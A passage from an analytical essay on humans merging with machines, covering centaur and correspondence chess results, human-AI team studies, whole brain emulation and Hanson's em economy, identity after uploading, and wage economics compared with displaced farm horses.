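University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* makes a broader comparison, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate every move in 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone in those years. If teams and machines had played equally well, teams would have taken about half of the top 100 places. They took 85 when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly under half when ranked by the size of the errors. The error measures seem more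 relevant, since a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that the centaurs of those years outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone, but these mixed figures support only a weaker conclusion, that people were probably adding a little.

In freestyle games, the human mostly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, cite tournament evidence that once strong engines were involved, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, while skill at selecting, tuning and managing engines began to matter. They argue that the human contribution can therefore change as machines improve, rather than disappear.

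That hope is reasonable, but people did not keep their new role for long. Engines became so strong that having a person choose between them was pointless. Later, engines built on different principles made the choice worthwhile again, but by 2024, Marginal Revolution reports, a program was making it. Anyone who expects people to keep moving to higher-level work has to explain why machines will not take over that work too, as they did in chess.

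### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

In correspondence chess, opponents send each other moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. The players in the world final that began in 2020 had 50 days for every ten moves. If a person can add anything to an engine's analysis, they should be able to do it with this much time.

For a long while, human players still added something to their engines' analysis in correspondence chess. Leonardo Ljubicic, a Croatian engineer who won the world title, spent two or three hours a day on analysis and twice that at weekends, and ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament* described the human factor in his games as a help rather than a source of error. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship, gives an example from his own play in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*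 (Edwards, 2023). The engines of the time recommended castling, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the pawn was worthless because his opponent could block the position permanently. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame that the engines could not calculate deeply enough to evaluate, and won. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that had been missed in both human and engine analysis because at first sight it loses a piece.

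Edwards writes that neural-network engines, which learn to judge positions from examples, then changed everything within about two years. The last three world finals support his claim.

| World final | Games | Draws | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020 to 2022 | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd, 2022 to 2025 | 136 | 126 | 10, all after a player's death |
| 34th, since December 2024 | 105, of which 54 percent had finished by August 2026 | All so far | None so far |

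The figures for the 32nd final come from a forum tally, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One player lost 13 times, and only 4 of the 120 games between the other players had a winner. Edwards took the title with two wins and fourteen draws, and he says one of the wins came from a clerical error. In the 33rd final, all ten wins followed the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, as Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Ten players shared the title. In the next year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) calls it unfortunate that every finished game of the 34th final is a draw.

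Other events look much the same. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts draws at around 98 percent of games in many tournaments. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, helped set up a trial tournament with a scoring system meant to separate the players again. Under this system, a draw with more material left on the board is worth more than a draw with less.

These results suggest a human contribution close to zero. If an unattended engine had played in the 33rd final and drawn every game, each finalist who also drew every game would have contributed 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points per game. The final had no such entrant, so the zero is an inference, but a strong one. If people were adding much to their engines, some would add more than others and would sometimes win.

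The score could also understate what the human contributes. Experts have believed since the nineteenth century that chess is a draw if neither side errs, so even a brilliant idea earns only a draw against an opponent who never errs. In his game against Sergey Osipov, Edwards spent 38 moves forcing a single pawn to advance one square, while avoiding the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, a forum thread that quotes his account, he calls it a sequence "that no computer would consider or find". He may be right, but the game was still drawn after 119 moves.

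Where people still affect the result, they mostly make it worse. Edwards advises players to give up their favourite openings if the engine rates them lower, and in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) he counts his own beloved Kan Sicilian among the defences that now risk a loss. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread that Uski (2023) started, one member guessed that the final might see only one win, when somebody miscopied the engine's move.

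Observers disagree about when centaurs stopped being useful. The essayist Gwern, whom avturchin (2018) quotes in *Gwern about centaurs*, thought they had been useful in chess for barely a decade, and in Go for a year at best. Yet Edwards was still winning with human ideas in 2017. The period was short by either account, and both could be right, because a person can find things in months of thought that they would miss in an hour.

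### A gap of 770 points

Engines now play at a level of about 3600 Elo, according to Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. The fourth-highest rating that any human has reached is 2830, which Levon Aronian achieved in 2014, as Biel Chess Festival's *Aronian wins the Biel Masters on his debut* (2026) notes. The gap is 3600 − 2830 = 770 points, so the engine's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−770/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.0119) ≈ 0.988

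Aronian at his best would expect to score about 1.2 points in 100 games. If he never won, he would draw roughly one game in 43.

This figure is less exact than it looks, because human ratings come from games between people and engine ratings from games between engines. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions about engine games unchanged but widen the apparent gap with humans by 200. Only games between people and engines could show how the two scales line up. Replying to a reader, Friedel passes on an expert's guess that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. The champion would still lose almost every game, but that score of 0.05 per game is about four times what the formula gives and corresponds to a gap of only about 510 points.

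A much weaker partner can still be useful, as the New Hampshire amateurs may well have been to their engines. The weaker partner's good moves must come where the stronger one goes wrong, and somebody must be able to tell when that is happening. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated teams that paired a program imitating human players with a superhuman engine, and an expert recognised few of the advantages that one partner had over the other. A human partner has the same difficulty recognising them in every position and, like the doctor with her X-rays, has fewer mistakes to catch as the machine improves.

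### Teams outside chess

Gwern's critics replied that we can learn little about the rest of life from a game with fixed rules and no hidden information. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had willingly generalised from chess when its lesson was comforting. This is a fair criticism of them, but it does not show that the gloomy lesson generalises any better.

The largest body of evidence from other fields is the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found no synergy on average. They registered their method in advance, so that they could not adjust it to suit the results, and found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes (standardised comparisons). The marketing site Martech Zone gives the average result as a Hedges' g of −0.23, which means that the pair scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever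 partner was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. The site also wrongly claims that pairs did worse than either partner alone. On average, they did better than the unaided person.

The study's average combines results that differed by task. According to MIT Sloan, where the study was done, combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed on tasks that people do better than AI, and on tasks that involve creating content. The first finding weakens the case for merging, because the list of tasks that people do better shrinks as AI improves. The second is more encouraging, because an advertisement or a story has no single right answer, and the person drafting it can throw away nine of the machine's suggestions and keep the tenth.

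The figure of −0.23 also describes an earlier generation of AI partners. The doctor's arithmetic suggests that the person's share has since shrunk on questions with right answers, but that prediction still needs to be tested in a new trial. Chess researchers could most easily test whether people and machines do better together, but they seldom do. Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted the chess research of 2023 to 2026 into 84 groups of related studies, and only seven of these assessed the question.

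Scientific research is harder to score. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* could compare each pair's work with a known answer or an agreed measure of quality, but a new research question has neither. Suppose that a mathematician and an AI model prove a new theorem together. She might have chosen the approach that made the proof possible, or she might only have saved the model a few hours of work. To work out her contribution, we would need to know how far the model would have got without her, and their joint credit does not show that.

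*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the lesson of centaur chess to the laboratory, arguing that the amount of human control should depend on the task. A scientist could let an AI system choose routine experiments but require human approval for any that are dangerous or irreversible. Requiring approval for every step might slow the work without making it more reliable.

This is sensible advice, but it changes the human's role. The scientist who approves a dangerous experiment may understand it less well than the machine that designed it. She is there because somebody has to answer for the consequences, and because a day's delay does little harm compared with an explosion. These are reasons to keep her in the laboratory, but they don't show that she improves its science.

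### Why people still pay to watch

Chess is still popular nearly three decades after Kasparov lost in 1997, though some people expected the public to lose interest. The website Chess.com has 250 million users, according to *AI in Chess* (2026), one person's survey of the subject. That count probably includes many people who no longer play, but even a tenth of it would be remarkable for a contest that machines have already won. FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, reports that it has raised prize funds. In February 2026 Magnus Carlsen won $100,000 of the $300,000 on offer at a three-day world championship in Germany, as Behrend (2026) reports in *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*. "Freestyle" here means that the pieces start in shuffled positions, although the word once meant that players could bring any computer they liked.

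Chess that allows engines has a tiny following by comparison. Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director’s Report to Congress*, puts it at "no more than a few thousand worldwide". The ICCF was short of money that year, and its members were considering proposals to abolish prize money and raise entry fees by half. The 34th world final started with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 who were qualified and willing.

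Engines are not the only reason correspondence chess has struggled. A game that takes two years was never going to attract as many people as one that takes ten minutes. Some players clearly still enjoy it, and entries for the preliminary round of its world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. Still, if the public mainly wanted the best possible moves, correspondence chess should be doing better.

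Most spectators want to see one person try to beat another. They want to know whether Carlsen will stay calm when he is short of time, and engines don't feel that pressure. Mistakes are part of the attraction too. The Spectator Australia (2022) reports that 75 percent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, against fewer than 25 percent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. An even smaller share of games between engines have a winner, and the organisers of the main engine championship have to control how the games begin to keep them interesting.

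Chess computers have made people better at chess, Kasparov argues, whereas cars do not make anybody run faster. He therefore calls the common comparison between chess and running, which survived the car, spurious. A child in a country without coaches can now practise against a top-level opponent at home. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken it twenty more times, the youngest at twelve. Players have also learned new ideas from the machines. In an experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, researchers extracted concepts from the engine AlphaZero that were absent from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better.

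Preparing with engines may be the most successful merger of human and machine in chess, and it works because players stop using the engine before the game starts. It helps people compete with each other but does little to close the gap between them and the engines, and the audience does not seem to mind that gap.

One way to tell how far this extends to other work is to ask whether the customer would feel cheated on learning that a machine had secretly done the job. Carlsen's fans would be furious to learn that he had been secretly playing an engine's moves, even though the moves would have been better. But a player who wants to know whether last night's endgame was winning would not care whether a person or an engine worked it out.

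Chess has had customers of this second kind, and most of their business has gone to machines. By 2010 a $50 program could easily beat most grandmasters, and a talented child no longer needed a professional trainer from an early age. Some demand for human teachers survived. Kasparov, for example, was coaching the nineteen-year-old Carlsen at the time. But Carlsen was one of the best players in the world, and local trainers who used to play practice games with ten-year-olds found their lessons much harder to sell.

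Much paid work is more like solving a chess endgame, where only the right answer matters, than like playing a match, which people watch for the players. Nobody buys a tax return, a bridge calculation or a washing machine manual to admire the person who produced it. At a funeral or a concert, having a person do the work is a large part of what people want. Medicine has some of each, because a patient may be happy for a machine to examine a tissue sample but still want a person to explain the result. The preference for a person could weaken if human work becomes much more expensive, or among people who grew up with machines that explain things well.

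Even where demand for human performers lasts, it supports few of them. Nearly all of Chess.com's users are customers rather than paid players, and the prize money goes to a small group at the top, because anyone with an internet connection can watch Carlsen instead of their town's champion. The human game also depends on a ban on engines, which FIDE can enforce because spectators would not follow a player who left for a tournament that allowed engines. By contrast, a tax preparation company that used only human accountants would lose customers to the first rival that used machines, and an air force cannot stop its enemy from using drones.

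## Emulated brains: human minds that run as software

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, would replace the brain itself, whereas an implant or a chess engine leaves its user with an ordinary brain, which can pass on about ten bits a second. Engineers would build a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and run it on faster and faster machines. Moravec thought that nothing less would let people keep up. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) call the process "a complete merger of biological brains and computers". Nobody has emulated a person's brain, and people disagree about whether anybody has emulated a fly's.

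### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the first detailed plan, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. Software lines up the pictures, traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the points where neurons connect. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. The software also estimates the type of each cell and the strength of each connection.
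3. Programmers give every neuron a mathematical model and connect the models according to the diagram.
4. They link the program to a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain with no senses or muscles has nothing to respond to.
5. They run the program and compare its behaviour with the original's.

Brain emulation assumes that a mind can be copied without understanding how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers would need only a complete record of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts affect each other, just as a clerk can copy a letter in a language he can't read if he gets every stroke right.

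They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and I the input from its senses. The state changes by some rule f:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

An emulation has to follow the same rule f as the brain, while a simulation only has to produce nearly the same behaviour, by whatever means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diarist never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

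Even a good emulation would diverge from the original, because small differences can grow quickly in a network of neurons. Two copies that start out identical would soon have different thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this divergence as long as the errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise, because the emulation then does something the original might have done.

### From the fly to the human brain

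Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals. The next table compares the fruit fly with the mouse and the human, based on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | About 140,000 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 420 to 460 mm³ | About 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Largest volume of wiring reconstructed | The whole brain | 1 mm³, or 0.2 percent | 1 mm³, or 0.00007 percent |
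| Storage for images of the whole brain | 80 terabytes | About 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Models so far | Whole brain, with very simple neurons | Pieces of the cortex | Networks of human size with estimated wiring |

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and fills 30 million times the volume.

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, is surprisingly crude. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and tuned only one number for the whole brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 percent matched experiments on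 real flies.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, said it had connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder calling it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce "multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had published the older brain model but not its link to the body. That link seems to be the weak point. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the original scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles and instead matched brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories, because its connections never change.

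A better map, published in September 2026, covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, and has 166,700 neurons. Checking it by hand took 44 person-years, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Two days after publication, a graduate student working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a virtual fly flying in the video game Minecraft. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other people had the fly brain playing Doom and trading Bitcoin.

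The neuroscience writer Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of those whose code he could find, the fly's brain did not really turn what it sensed into movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had added so much trainable software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

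### What the wiring leaves out

Mineault calls a connectome "a partial, but important set of constraints". It records which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but not how strongly a synapse acts, how long its signal takes or how easily each neuron fires. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties, or about the chemicals that spread through brain tissue and change how whole groups of neurons behave.

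The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of it. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

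The gap is probably wider for people. Flies are born with much of their behaviour built into their wiring, which varies little from one fly to the next. The mammalian cortex relies more on learning. A typical human cortex with average connection strengths might see edges and hear vowels, but it would have no one's personal memories. An emulation of a particular person needs that person's connection strengths, and researchers can't yet read them from a preserved brain.

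Researchers could in principle fill the gap by recording the living brain first and fitting the model to the recordings. This may work for fish and flies, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure. The result would also be hard to check, because an emulation that chatted convincingly with the dead person's family might be a true copy or only a very good version of the diary program.

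Scanning a human brain would itself be a huge industrial project. Finishing within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. In the cubic millimetre that researchers have imaged, experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would need

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours,

or 150 million people working for a year. AI will cut this drastically, as it has already done for smaller brains. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But $100 for each human neuron still comes to $8.6 trillion.

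Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. One American project has allowed five years to map about 10 mm³ of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole. It uses two microscopes, and mapping the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of them. Eon therefore looks very unlikely to emulate a mouse by 2028 unless it has a much faster method.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what would happen if emulation worked. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers can copy human minds, which he calls ems, before anyone builds machines of human ability in another way. He then applies ordinary supply and demand:

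1. An em needs a computer to run on, and renting one costs c per hour.
2. While ems earn a wage w that is higher than c, whoever runs one more copy gains w − c per hour.
3. Making the copy costs almost nothing and takes no training, since it starts with everything the original knew. So people, or the ems themselves, make more copies.
4. As the number of workers rises, an extra worker adds less value, and w falls.
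5. Copying stops being worthwhile when w has fallen to about c.

At that point an ordinary em earns a subsistence wage, just enough to pay for the hardware that keeps it running.

Suppose, with invented figures, that programmers earn $100 an hour, the computer needed to run an emulated programmer costs $5 an hour, and every doubling in the number of programmers cuts the wage by a fifth. After 13 doublings, there are 8,192 programmers for each original one and the wage is 100 × 0.8¹³ ≈ $5.50. Another doubling would cut it to $4.40, less than the computer costs, so copying stops before then. If computers run short, their rent rises and copying stops earlier, at a higher wage, but the ems still only break even because the extra money goes to the computers' owners.

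Human populations can escape this trap because children take twenty years to raise and parents can decide to have fewer. Restraint helps ems much less, because even if 99 programmers out of 100 refuse to be copied, copies of the hundredth can supply the whole market.

By the same arithmetic, most people who might want to upload could not support themselves as ems. If the best ems earn $5 an hour and their hardware costs $5 an hour, an em who does 10 percent less work would earn $4.50 and could not pay for its hardware. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Someone of average ability could perhaps live as an em on savings rather than wages.

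Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. A calendar day would then contain 1,000 days of experience:

1,000 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 2.7 years

An emulated mind, or em, running a thousand times faster than a human brain would get through a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. If a biological colleague took ten seconds to think about its question, the em would wait 10,000 seconds of its own time, or nearly three hours. Speech at ten bits a second would reach it at one bit every hundred seconds. Hanson expects the running cost to rise roughly in line with speed, so a fast em would cost about the same per hour of its own work as a slow one, and employers in a hurry would prefer the fast one.

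Current hardware is far from that speed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion very simple neurons that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics chips. Its makers estimated the wiring from brain scans, so it did not reproduce any particular person's brain. Running it a thousand times faster than real time would require a speed-up of 65,000 to 119,000 times. That is 16 or 17 doublings, which would take 32 to 34 years at one doubling every two years. The wait would be shorter with newer chips and longer with more realistic neurons.

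Hanson expects that people who stay biological would soon be unable to earn a living in competition with ems and would retire. Those who own shares or property could become very rich, at least for a while, because the em economy might double every month or so. Those with no savings, insurance or charitable help could starve. He also expects something else to replace the age of ems after only a year or two of calendar time, though a typical em would experience a thousand years or more in that period.

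Hanson doesn't think ems would be miserable. A simulated beach house would cost almost nothing, and most humans in history lived near subsistence, many of them presumably thinking their lives worth living. But a peasant with a bad harvest could forage or beg, while an em that can't pay its rent stops running at once, without its landlord having to do anything. Even a contented em could therefore have very little power to refuse a bad offer.

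### When other machines are cheaper

Hanson's story depends on emulation arriving first, but AI is far ahead. The most advanced emulation is of a fly, and it can't form long-term memories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. AI could speed up their work, as it did for the student with the Minecraft fly, but as with brain implants, that help may come too late.

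Emulation could still come later. A friendly superintelligence might scan anyone who asked, and those people could live on as software for as long as somebody paid for the computers. Because they would not be economically necessary, they would depend on others valuing them for their own sake.

Arriving first would also not protect ems for long if machines built from scratch turned out cheaper to run. Employers would pay an em no more than such a machine costs for the same work. Once that cost fell below the cost of the em's hardware, the em could no longer earn even Hanson's subsistence wage, which would cover the hardware. If the hardware cost $5 an hour and the rival machine $1, the em would be $4 short for each hour it worked.

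Emulations would probably face cheaper rivals, because an emulation has to reproduce whatever evolution put into the brain, including the parts that control digestion and make people afraid of spiders. A machine designed to do accounts needs none of those parts. Using an emulated accountant might be like simulating an old calculator's entire circuitry to add two numbers that the computer could add directly. The cost gap would be smaller for work that uses nearly everything in a human mind, such as comforting a frightened child, though such work might no longer pay.

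Ems could respond by cutting costs in the same way. Engineers would remove what the job does not require, speed up the rest and add new abilities. Feygin and colleagues think emulations would probably evolve quickly into superintelligences or be modified into them by others. They therefore want the first person to upload to be a benevolent volunteer aged 21 to 65, chosen as carefully as the first astronauts. Careful selection is sensible but may not help much, because it determines only what the mind is like before the editing starts. For example, an em might miss her children and work a little more slowly because of it. Her employer could offer to keep her running if she agrees to have the feeling removed. If she refuses, a copy of her made before the feeling grew so strong may accept.

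A few thousand such edits could leave a very capable mind with hardly anything human in it. Each edit might look reasonable, but would come from the same competition that uploading was supposed to help people survive. Emulation would close the capability gap between people and machines, but the copies would still compete with each other. Hanson's critics might reasonably propose a law that requires a minimum wage for copies or limits their number, but it would have to apply nearly everywhere, or the work would move to wherever copies were cheapest.

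### Is the copy the one who wanted to survive?

The philosopher Torres writes in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised after he dies. If the company succeeds and a program wakes up with his memories and sense of humour, would he have survived, or would he be dead while something else remembered his life?

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), presses this question on people who believe that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could run as well as a brain. Her argument goes roughly like this:

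1. If you are the pattern, then anything with your pattern is you.
2. A scan that left your brain unharmed could create a program with your pattern.
3. You and the program would then lead separate lives, and you could die while it went on. So the program isn't you.
4. Having your pattern is therefore not enough to make something you.
5. Destroying your brain during the scan would not change what the program is. It would only remove the person who could have objected.

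Someone could reply that survival also requires an unbroken path through space and time, as when a child grows into an adult. Scanning a sliced brain and then starting a program in a data centre does not seem to provide such a path.

The philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested a way to upload a mind without a break in continuity. In *The Singularity* (2010), he imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of a man's brain each month with an electronic part that works exactly the same way, until after 100 months the whole brain is electronic. The man should survive the first operation, since people survive losing more than that in a stroke. If he survives each operation, he survives all of them. Chalmers is therefore much more hopeful about gradual uploading than about a sudden scan that destroys the brain.

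Small steps can add up to a large change, which is a problem for this appealing argument. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The surgeons could also keep the old pieces and reassemble them in another room. The result would be a living brain made of the original cells, and its owner would not think he had moved into a computer.

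Some philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, think that personal identity matters less than it seems. On that view, a copy that loves your children and finishes your book gives you most of what you should want from survival. A father dying when his daughter is four might agree, but he might find the copy much less comforting if his fear is that he will stop having experiences.

Gradual replacement has a more serious problem as a defence of merger. Chalmers's surgeons put in parts that do exactly what the old ones did, so the man ends up no cleverer than before, but people who want to keep up with superintelligence need parts that do more. The closer each part comes to the original, the stronger the reason to think the man survives, and the less he gains. A faithful copy could run faster, but it would still make human mistakes. Once the surgeons begin to improve his judgement and add new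 senses, Schneider can ask how much of his mental pattern may change before it belongs to someone else, and those who think a person is such a pattern have no agreed answer.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that ordinary life also changes people a great deal. A woman of forty shares few opinions with herself at four, but nobody thinks the child died. She seems to remain the same person because the changes came slowly, each stage grew out of the one before, and she had some say in them. A merger could meet these conditions if people took decades over it and could turn back. Competition would make these conditions harder to meet, because an em that wants ten years to get used to its new memory will lose work to one that installs it overnight.

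The problem begins when a device writes to the brain or takes over part of its work, and it grows with the share of a person's decisions that the device makes. Implants that only read signals, such as Neuralink's, don't raise it, because their users keep the brains they had.

### Merger as extinction

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres argues that a successful merger would itself be human extinction, because *Homo sapiens* would be gone if every human became software. Torres regards uploaded minds as a new species, since they would not age and could share memories directly until the boundaries between them began to dissolve. Leithauser made a similar complaint about Moravec in 1989, but Torres goes further and calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who believes that posthumans should replace humanity.

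Some of Altman's remarks support Torres. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge is uploading our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. But he also counts close friendship with a chatbot as a merge, and that kind would leave the species intact. Torres writes that Altman expects people who refuse to merge to be enslaved, but this is Torres's inference. In the passage Torres quotes, Altman was describing a future without any merge, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

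Whether Torres is right about extinction depends partly on what we want to preserve. If everyone alive freely chose to upload, and Chalmers is right that they would all survive, the species would end without anyone dying. Someone who cares more about people than about their biology might see this as a kind of migration. If Schneider is right, the same event would kill eight billion people, even though the resulting programs would report that it had gone well.

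Torres also argues that the billionaires who own the technology would never let everyone else upload. That is a guess about their motives, but the wages Hanson predicts give a firmer reason to expect the same result, because even with generous owners, most uploads could not earn enough to pay for their own computers. People who were not uploaded would stay biological, so this kind of merger would not end the species by itself. They would live alongside minds that think a thousand times faster and no longer need them for any work.

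## Horses and engines: what happens to wages when machines can do every job

People who keep their biological brains would have to compete for work with machines, and perhaps with uploaded minds. Writers who doubt that anyone would still hire these people often compare them to working horses.

### The last jobs of the working horse

The number of horses on American farms peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, according to the blog post *1938* (2013), and had roughly halved by the start of 1939. The average horse was then worth $84, down from about $106 in 1910 to 1914. Prices fell even though horses had become scarcer, because farmers' demand for horses was falling faster than the number of horses.

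Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counted mules as well and found that the number of animals fell 87 percent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954. Lorries took over hauling on roads. The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had on farms until tractors replaced them.

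Horses never lost the ability to work. Csorba reports that in 1956 farmers still used them for about 12 percent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters and 9 percent of the land turned with ordinary ploughs. They lasted longest in the South, where many farmers grew a few acres of cotton or tobacco and could not afford a tractor. But about two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days, and they had to feed the animals all year.

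A horse's wage is the cost of its feed and stabling. Suppose, with invented figures, that this is $100 a year and that the owner would have to pay $150 to get the same work done any other way, so the horse is worth keeping. Then a neighbour buys a tractor and offers to do the work for $60. The horse can still do everything it did before, but it now saves its owner only $60 and costs him $100, so he sells it. By 1956, nearly half of the horses and mules leaving farms went to slaughter for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

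The third premise of the argument for displacement is that those who add no capability lose their place. The horse in this example adds $60 worth of work a year but still loses its place, because its keep costs more than that.

### What the slower worker can earn

The economics blogger Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses comparative advantage to argue that people could do much better than horses, even if machines surpass them at everything. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less other output to do so than others would, even if it is worse at producing everything.

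Suppose that a machine and a person can each make two goods, A and B.

| | A in an hour | B in an hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is 100 times as good as the person at making A and 25 times as good at making B. But its owner gives up 2 units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. She should therefore make B and trade it for A.

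She can make 2 units of B in an hour, and she will accept no less than 1 unit of A for them, since she could make that much A herself in the same time. The machine's owner will pay at most 4 units of A, because the machine would need 2/50 = 0.04 hours to make 2 units of B and could make 4 units of A in that time. Her hourly wage therefore lies between 1 and 4 units of A. At a wage of 3, she is 2 units better off than if she made A herself, and the owner is 1 unit better off than if the machine made the B.

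If there are few people and many machines, her wage will be close to 4 units of A an hour. The 2 B she makes each hour can't meet the demand for B, so machines have to make some too. The price of B then settles at 2 units of A, which is how much A a machine forgoes to make one B.

### A ceiling that can fall

The upper limit can be written as a general rule:

wage ≤ machine time needed for the person's hourly output × rental price of the machine

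The rental price is what somebody would pay to use the machine for an hour. If the machine can produce 100 units of A in that time, the rental price is at most 0.04 × 100 = 4.

Suppose that owners keep copying the machine while the supply of land and energy stays fixed. Competition for land and energy raises their prices. A machine still makes 100 units of A an hour, but 90 of them go to whoever supplies its land and energy, so nobody will pay more than 10 to rent the machine itself. The ceiling on the person's wage falls to 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. If food and shelter cost her 0.5 units for every hour she works, she cannot live on her wage.

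She could go back to making A for herself, at 1 unit an hour, but she would need land and energy too. If she pays the same rate for them as the machine's owner, 0.9 for each unit of A, she keeps only 0.1. Her possible wage has fallen from between 1 and 4 to between 0.1 and 0.4. She still has a comparative advantage in B, and both sides still gain from the trade, but she earns less than the living cost of 0.5. That figure is optimistic, since growing food takes land, which has become expensive.

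The rule also assumes that dealing with a person takes no machine time. If explaining the job to her and checking her work takes 0.01 hours of machine time, she saves the owner only 0.03 hours, and at the original rental price her ceiling drops from 4 to 3. If it takes 0.05 hours, she uses more machine time than she saves, and the owner would turn her down even if she worked for nothing. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions don't hold in a world of strong AI, and the assumption that coordination takes no machine time seems to be one of them.

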